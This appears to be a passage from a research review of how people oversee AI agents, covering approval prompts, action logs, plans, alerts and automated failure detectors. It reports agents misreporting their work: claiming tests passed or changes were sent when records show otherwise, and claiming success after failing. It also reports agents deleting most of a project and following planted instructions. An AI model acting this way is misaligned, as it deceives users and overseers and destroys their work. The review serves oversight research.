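*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, where users and developers report software problems. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm.

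The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, often by switching on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

Neither users who approve uninformative prompts nor users who switch prompts off are good evidence of fading attention. An attentive user could approve an uninformative prompt too, and a user who has switched prompts off has none to get used to. Zhong and colleagues attribute switching prompts off to the burden of answering hundreds of them in a session, which is closer to the workload explanation. A safeguard can also stay off after the reason for turning it off has passed. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later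 deleted 90% of the project.

The reports raise doubts about how well users can learn whether an agent deserves their trust. In the incident and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. The agent would have looked more reliable than it was to a user who relied on its own messages. The collection contains only failures and weaknesses, so it can't show how often people approve good actions or whether their checking changed with experience.

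### Studies that separate the causes

Two studies from other fields come closer to separating the explanations. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people supervised a simulated aircraft's autopilot on two days. The autopilot chose the wrong way round an obstacle in 7% of cases on one day and 40% on the other. About every two minutes, the researchers asked participants what they were thinking about and how much they trusted the system.

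Participants trusted the less reliable autopilot less, as they should have, but their minds wandered to unrelated matters about as often with either one. Across both conditions, the share of answers reporting this rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Attention faded while the error rate stayed fixed, and trust did not explain the change. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Each session also lasted less than an hour, so the study is more relevant to the drop in refusals by Anthropic's paid testers, from 17% to 5%, than to a reviewer's habits over months.

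*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to separate the effects of workload from those of habituation. The clinicians' software reminded them about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Ignoring a reminder is comparable to approving an agent's request without reading it.

Clinicians with more patients or appointments were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although habituation would predict a decline. "Workload" may therefore be too broad a term, since an agent's user might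 read three requests properly on a busy day but skim the fiftieth on a day with little else to do.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians whose patients and habits differed, so the link between repeated reminders and acceptance may not be causal. A repeated reminder is also often less useful than a new one, so ignoring it can be reasonable. Sensible judgement and inattention can therefore produce the same record, even in a study designed to separate the causes of fatigue.

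### A test with planted errors

The evidence so far shows that many people approve more or check less as they gain experience, probably for several reasons at once, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. These would be useful warnings, but a practised reviewer may also be quicker without missing more.

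Researchers could test this directly by planting errors. They would keep using the same version of an agent so that its true error rate stayed fixed, and insert known errors of similar difficulty at random intervals over several months. The planted errors would have to be harmless, as in Anthropic's tester study, and count towards the fixed error rate, because making errors more common can change how people respond.

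A fall in the catch rate during the first weeks would be ambiguous, because users might be learning that the agent rarely fails. Once they had enough experience to judge it, earned trust would give them no further reason to check less. If the catch rate kept falling while the agent's quality and the number of requests stayed the same, fading attention would be the better explanation. Habituation might also level off, so researchers would need to change one condition at a time for randomly chosen groups:

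| Change after the first months | If trust is earned | If attention has faded | If workload is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes more errors that users can see | Catch rate rises | Little change | Little change |
| Users get fewer requests a day | Little change | Little immediate change | Catch rate rises |

Researchers would also need to record false alarms and plant many errors. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% would require roughly 95 planted errors in each period, even if every decision were independent. At one planted error per 200 actions, that is about 19,000 actions per period, or 380 for each of 50 people.

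Other industries already test their workers on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks, but they know of no published equivalent for the people who review what those checks send them.

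They also warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. In a study lasting months, participants could grow more suspicious each time they found a planted error, which could hide a real decline in attention. Researchers could check for this by giving another group the same work but no planted errors until the final month. If that group then caught fewer than participants who had encountered them throughout, the test had probably kept the others alert.

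## Whether action logs, plans and summaries help people find errors

People often check an agent's work only after it has finished, when they have to rely on the product's record of what the agent did. The most complete record is usually the action log. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that use a web browser, the log contains the task, the planned steps, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. The answer appears in a final message.

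A full log can be too long to read, while a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents leave out of their final message to the user. Agents took a median of 59 actions per session and made a median of four claims in that message. On average, the message mentioned 9.4% of the actions. If one action was wrong and the agent chose at random which actions to mention, a user who read only the final message would have about a one in eleven chance of seeing that action mentioned.

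In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in an AI model's written reasoning complained that it was too long and had no summary. But even a short log may not help people notice a problem. The browser-game players overlooked a malicious script displayed just above the prompt.

### What people missed with an existing log

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several ways of presenting a log in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI as it was and ran three tasks at once:

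| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These failures involve both the person and the agent, so they don't measure only whether people noticed errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which changed the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

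The one failed pizza order shows how a person can read a log and still miss an error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

The participant checked the log when they needed to check the cart. They expected three items and the log listed three, so reading it more carefully would only have reassured them. Counting the items in the cart would have been a more useful check and takes a few seconds. A shorter or better organised log would not have helped if it had still listed three items.

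### A flowchart, linked citations and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter presentations by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the original log.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
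| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | A short written account, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the specification may have done best because its errors were easier to find.

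Participants' comments give a better reason to be wary of the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read all the reviews or only the first.

Participants also struggled when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the original log eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They ranked the original log highest on average for helping them check an answer, although they liked using it least.

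### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The interface in the third study combined the checklist with the full log. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as choosing the most common breed for a question about dogs. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing log. Half of the answers were wrong.

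| | Existing log | New interface | Effect size g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time taken over all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

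The effect size g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare seconds with points on a confidence scale:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the existing log) / s

When people missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface. Dividing this by the standard deviation s (about 1.34) and multiplying by J, a correction for small samples (about 0.96), gives an effect size g of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

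The accuracy gain was only two judgements, from 35 correct out of 48 with the existing log to 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from people wrongly rejecting fewer right answers. In this sample, the new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

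With only 12 people, the study can't rule out that the design helps. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for the time taken to find an error includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. As a rough guide, a study in which 12 people each try two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences.

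The rise in confidence is still plausible, because the checklist's green ticks gave participants another reason to believe the log's errors. If the log wrongly described a requirement as met, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked it as met in the checklist too. They did this deliberately, since software that built a checklist from the agent's account would repeat the agent's mistakes.

The test may also have hidden a benefit of one interface over the other, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

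*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement, though on a narrower question. It tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log.

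Those questions told people what to look for, so the results show that a good display helps someone investigate a problem they already suspect. The quicker error-finding in the checklist study may be a weaker version of the same benefit. Neither study shows that a display leads people to suspect a problem. VibeTrace, for example, highlights failed actions in red, but this highlighting does not mark defects that occur without a failed action.

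### Whether taking part in the plan helps

A plan is much shorter than a log, and a user can correct it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people also learn when to trust an agent by taking part in its planning and execution. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Some participants could edit the plan and others could not. Within each of those groups, some approved or corrected each action and others let the agent run.

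Three of the six plans were flawed. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The average was about 0.50 in all four groups. Someone who couldn't edit the plans and trusted every one would have scored exactly 0.50. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust in the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% had calibrated trust in the flawed ones. Taking part in the execution did not help people judge its outcome either; the average was about 0.65 in every group.

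The measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The plan for the credit card payment was flawed, yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help, so many people whose trust counted as miscalibrated had predicted the outcome correctly. The plan for the trip had the top rating, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without help, because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants could not have found that error by judging the plan correctly.

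Participation improved the results in some tasks and worsened them in others. Participants' edits lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. In a currency task, the original plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to only 10–13%. Correcting actions during the trip task raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%. People who took part also reported a heavier workload and less confidence, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

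He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. One participant wrote of them, "I do not find any space for improvement". This fits with Chen and colleagues' comparison of oversight strategies, in which planning did more to prevent problems than to help people correct them.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more acceptable

Plans, logs and summaries all explain an agent's behavior, and research from before agents were common gives reason to doubt that explanations help people find errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

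Later results are a little less discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation by asking people to judge an AI's answers to exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each group had 25 people, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well people tell good from bad, calculated here from the published rates:

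| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped. People did accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, which would matter for an agent whose mistakes could do serious harm. But with about 100 judgements behind each percentage, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

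Explanations can help a lot when they make an error obvious. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied on the AI less when an explanation made its mistake easy to see than when they got a written or highlighted explanation. Nobody given the first kind of explanation followed the AI when it was wrong. The researchers describe people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. On this account, the pizza log failed because it gave the participant something to read without making the cart easier to check.

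Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that these functions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People tended to do better with designs they trusted and liked less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

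It is less clear whether this works for an agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed asking users what assumption an approval rests on, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question. The researchers showed 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before the final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine that a key step failed or changed, some did both, and some did neither.

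People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better than those who did the "what if" exercise, which involved imagining a changed step, but not significantly better than those who had no exercise. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds of an accurate judgement were about half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. The study therefore gives little reason to add the assumptions exercise to a product. Participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although those who did it missed the most errors.

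### Records that the agent does not write

The pizza log misled its reader because the agent itself had written the claim about the three items. In most products, the software that runs the agent also records each command, file edit or web request as the agent makes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' own accounts with these records in 5,851 real coding sessions and found mismatches. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the record showed only searches through the test files and no command that would run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the record contained no command to do so.

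The researchers drew no conclusion about how often agents' messages make false claims, because the AI model that matched claims to actions was far more lenient than a human reader. Their figure for omitted actions is more reliable, since lenient matching can only make a message look more complete than it was. Messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code, so users can't treat an incomplete summary as a warning sign.

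They also tested whether agents' final messages resemble their plans more than their actions. For each session, they turned the plan, the record and the final message into sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

repair = (share of the message's sequence found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the record)

A positive score means the message matches the plan better than it matches what happened. The median score across all sessions was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because a typical message contains only four claims, and it doesn't show that agents intended to mislead.

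A user who checks the agent's final message against its plan could be misled, because the two may match best when the agent has done something else. Checking the plan against the software's record of the agent's actions avoids this problem, but a difference between them is not necessarily an error. Agents skipped about 28% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan.

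A record kept by software has gaps of its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. The most useful evidence depends on the error:

| Error | Agent's own account | Software's record of actions | The result itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims to have run tests but did not | Looks complete | Contains no test command | Running the tests shows whether they pass |
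| The agent guesses a price | Useful only if the agent mentions the guess | Lists the pages it opened | Looks like any other price |
| An item is missing from the cart | Lists three items | May list three attempts to add one | The cart holds two |
| The agent messages someone the user had not approved | May leave the message out | Lists the recipient, but not whether the user agreed | The message is in the sent folder |

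The agent's account is therefore still useful, particularly for guesses and assumptions that a list of commands doesn't record. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on observable actions. But in one of the researchers' examples, a user who had already inspected three failed actions read the agent's closing summary to learn why it had not produced a web page. In it, the agent explained that it lacked permission to write files. The user would have taken longer to work this out from the failed commands alone.

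Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest combining the two. An interface could link each action the agent claims to the command that carried it out, and flag any claimed outcome that no recorded action verified. For example, it would flag "All tests pass" if the record contained no test run. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice the flag or act on it. For the pizza order, the software would also have to read the cart after the last click, because three recorded attempts to add an item don't prove that three items were added.

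*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose passwords, private messages and workers' activity to people who don't need to see them. It recommends storing one common record, showing each reader only the part they need, and linking every part to the same underlying action so that later explanations can't depart from what happened.

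## Whether alerts help, and what false alarms cost

Someone who reads a log or a summary has to decide where to look. Alerting software checks every action and flags some, and the user looks closely only at those, so they judge a few actions instead of searching through thousands. How much this helps depends on how often the software flags safe actions and how often it misses harmful ones.

### How many alerts are real

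Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, one in 1,000 of which is harmful, and a detector catches 89% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The 89% is the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's automated check blocked in Anthropic's tester study.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 1,998 | 2,087 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 97,902 | 97,913 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

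Only 89 of the 2,087 alerts, or about 4%, are real. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, h the detector's catch rate and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Safe actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so a small change in the false alarm rate (f) affects the share of alerts that are real far more than a large change in the detection rate (h). A detector that caught every harmful action but still flagged 2% of safe ones would raise that share only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 47%. At 0.4%, the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage check wrongly blocked its employees' harmless actions, the share would be 18%.

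Even with the detector that has a 2% false alarm rate, reading only the alerts would take about 17 hours at 30 seconds per action, compared with 833 hours for reading every action. Harmful actions are also 43 times as common among the alerts as among all actions, which should make users more willing to refuse.

But a user who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time, and might conclude from that record that the alerts are useless. The safe actions that users review are also ones the software flagged as suspicious. If they look suspicious to people for the same reasons, telling them apart from harmful actions will be harder than judging ordinary actions.

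### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the system raises an alert, such as stopping an agent whenever a red banner appears. Reliance is acting as if all is well when there is no alert, such as reading email because no banner has appeared. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to commission errors.

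In a 2007 experiment with 32 students, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert), while missed problems seemed to affect only reliance. An alert system that often flags safe actions may therefore fail to save its users time, because they respond less to alerts and also go back to checking for themselves.

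A user can reasonably rely on the detector enough to check unflagged actions much less often. In the example above, 11 of the 97,913 unflagged actions are harmful, or about one in 8,900, compared with one in 1,000 among all actions. Whether it is sensible to stop checking unflagged actions altogether depends on what the software does with a flagged action and on what the user would otherwise have caught.

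Anthropic's paid testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that Claude Code's check missed. Because the check blocks flagged actions itself, a user like them would lose very little protection by not reviewing the other actions. If the software only raises alerts, the user still has to respond to them. Someone who ignores everything else would need to act on at least 15% of the real alerts to match the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught without alerts.

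Relying on the absence of an alert does more harm when the user has information that the software lacks. In Ji and colleagues' ambiguous maintenance tasks, the check stopped only 19% of unauthorised actions. A user who could recognise half of them, because they knew which branches they wanted to keep, would let many more through by relying on the check alone. The user couldn't tell this from the absence of an alert, because an action that the check approved looks the same as one that it never reviewed.

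### How accurate an alert has to be

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is the source of the standard estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help its users. They combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people benefited more from more reliable aids. Below a reliability of about 0.70, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered most when people had a heavy workload, probably because they then depended more on the aid.

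According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend on automation less as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it below a reliability of about 0.75, even if they would do better to ignore it.

The 0.70 threshold doesn't apply directly to AI agents. Studies in this area usually measure reliability as the share of the aid's judgements that are correct, which is a poor measure when problems are very rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time. The detector in the example is right 98% of the time, well above the threshold, even though 96% of its alerts are false.

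The measure d′, which doesn't depend on how rare harmful actions are, gives the same result. A reliability of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of 1.35, and the example detector's d′ is about 3.3. The detector is very good at telling harmful actions from safe ones, but its users would still see mostly false alarms.

People can also underuse a good aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people sorted signals from noise with an aid whose d′ was 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. The aid also estimated its own certainty. People working with it still performed poorly, close to the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and they combined their own judgements with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. These participants judged every signal themselves, which may explain the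 apparent conflict with studies of over-reliance. An agent's user often has other work to do and may not have formed a judgement to compare with the agent's output.

### What people do with browser warnings

Web browsers have shown security alerts to ordinary users for many years, on a far larger scale than any study of AI agents. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), recorded what people did with more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings when the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the genuine site.

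| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings, so alerts can work. The differences between the warnings are also what one would expect if false alarms make people more likely to ignore a warning. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, but an SSL warning often means only that a website is badly configured. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning.

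Chrome users ignored SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, but false alarms can't explain the difference. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If someone left one faulty site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one ignored warning out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten. Chrome also completely blocked certain important sites when they had an SSL error, which removed some warnings that people would probably have obeyed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

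In Chrome, people ignored the most common kind of SSL error most often and most quickly. Errors about an unknown certificate issuer made up 56% of the total, and people continued past 82% of them, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificate errors made up 18%, and people continued past 57% of them, half the time within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. An expired certificate may also surprise people more, because the site used to work.

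Extra clicks and links to explanations, two common ideas in warning design, had little effect. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people dismissed Chrome's. People clicked the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Adding a second "Are you sure?" to an AI agent's alerts, or putting the reason for an alert behind a link, might help equally little. However, a later paper listed on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page reports that improved warnings had raised the share of people who obey them.

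Familiarity can also make people less likely to heed an alert. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently obeyed malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but responded less predictably when they knew the site. A developer might likewise dismiss an alert about a script they run every day, even if an agent had just changed what the script does.

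In laboratory experiments with slightly older versions of Firefox's SSL warning, 55% to 80% of people ignored the warning, compared with 33% in real use. In one experiment, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The artificial setting of Anthropic's study may likewise have made its testers refuse less often, but the difference between laboratory and real use for the browser warning is much smaller than the sixfold gap between the testers and the automated check.

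### Warnings that change their appearance

People quickly begin to tune out a repeated message. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, cites a study in which attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures.

In the first experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements for five days while showing them 260 images a day, including security warnings. Participants' attention declined during each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it also declined over the week.

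The second experiment measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store the researchers had built to install three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app required. The researchers told participants to reject any app that required one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and tested them on those four permissions beforehand. Participants believed that the store belonged to someone else and that its apps might be dangerous.

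Participants who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% by the end. For the others, the warning's colours, symbols and animations changed every time, and the rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

This decline occurred even though participants saw fewer than five warnings a day and more than a third of those listed a risky permission. Participants knew exactly what to look for, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. A user of an AI agent may see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all harmless, and have no list of forbidden actions to check them against.

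Changing a warning's appearance is easy, and it cut the decline by roughly two-thirds. But it works by making people look, and in the app store, anyone who looked could recognise the problem. A new colour would be less help to people like the browser-game players, who may not have understood the malicious script in front of them. The varied warnings were also still losing some of their effect after three weeks, and an agent's user may see them for years.

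### Telling people that an AI can be wrong

Many AI products display a general notice that the system can make mistakes. Unlike an alert, it doesn't point to any particular action. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain that tested whether such notices help. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

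| Experiment | What the warned group read | Errors with warning | Errors without warning | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | About 17% | About 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | The same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The error rates cover only the samples that the AI labelled wrongly. In the first experiment, warnings reliably reduced these errors only in the second half of the assisted samples. A third group in that experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as the warning gave, and had an error rate of 20%. Warnings clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and the warning made no significant difference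 while the AI was on.

The extra group, which had no AI, did the task almost perfectly, but people with AI support repeated its error on about a third of the samples it mislabelled. The AI did help with the opposite mix of colours, which it labelled correctly. Unaided people made errors on 13% of those samples, compared with 5% for people with the AI and the warning. Over all 60 samples, the published averages imply an error rate of about 6% with the AI and 3% without it.

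The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning made its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples. People who had read the warning made it on 15%, and people who had never used the AI made it on 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. As with Skitka's students, knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop them from following its wrong advice. A general notice may make people more cautious about everything, but they still have to find the bad recommendation themselves.

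### What current detectors catch

Detectors that flag individual actions have improved, though their published accuracy can be higher than it would be in daily use. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human annotators judged 1,000 of them misaligned, meaning the agent was following planted instructions, causing unintended harm or doing something irrelevant to the task.

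DeAction, a detector for misaligned actions, first runs a quick check that approves obviously suitable actions, such as opening the email program to send an email. For any other action, an AI model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. The best version caught 76.8% of misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. By calculation, it wrongly flagged about 7% of acceptable actions. Two earlier methods running on the same AI model wrongly flagged around 40% of them.

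In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whole runs that were going wrong. Their agent attempted 361 desktop tasks and failed 71. In 64 of those failures (90%), it finished by claiming success, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. It never used the command for reporting failure. Yet its written reasoning during failed runs included signs of trouble that the final message left out, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles".

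CURA looks for such signs without asking the agent. At every step it combines several measurements, including how much the agent is writing, how often it mentions changing its approach, and how unusual the changes on the screen are. These produce a score S, which is higher when the step looks less like a step in a successful run. The software keeps a running total W:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + S − 0.5)

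One odd step soon fades from the total, but a series of them builds up until W crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs, so that they could limit the false alarm rate without having examples of failure. They reported three settings:

| Detector | What it judges | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real in the test | Alarms that would be real if 1% of cases were bad |
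|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | Single actions | 76.8% | 7% | 90% | 10% |
| CURA, strict | Whole runs | 28.2% | 2.4% | 74% | 11% |
| CURA, medium | Whole runs | 42.3% | 6.6% | 61% | 6% |
| CURA, sensitive | Whole runs | 60.6% | 15.9% | 48% | 4% |

The last two columns differ so much because bad cases were common in both tests. Misaligned actions made up 44% of Ning and colleagues' collection, and CURA's agent failed 20% of its tasks. CURA's failure rate is closer to ordinary use, since an agent may well fail one task in five, but probably far fewer than 44% of its actions are misaligned. An alarm about a whole run is therefore more likely to be real than an equally accurate alarm about a single action, but the user then has to find out what went wrong.

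CURA's medium setting raised the alarm a median of 31 steps before the end of a failing run, which would leave a user time to intervene. It worked best when the agent struggled for a long time, catching 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, compared with 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks. The failures it missed were typically short and smooth, and ended with the agent confidently claiming success. In one document task, the agent perfectly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style. An agent that skips the March rows in a spreadsheet without any sign of trouble would probably not set off the alarm either.

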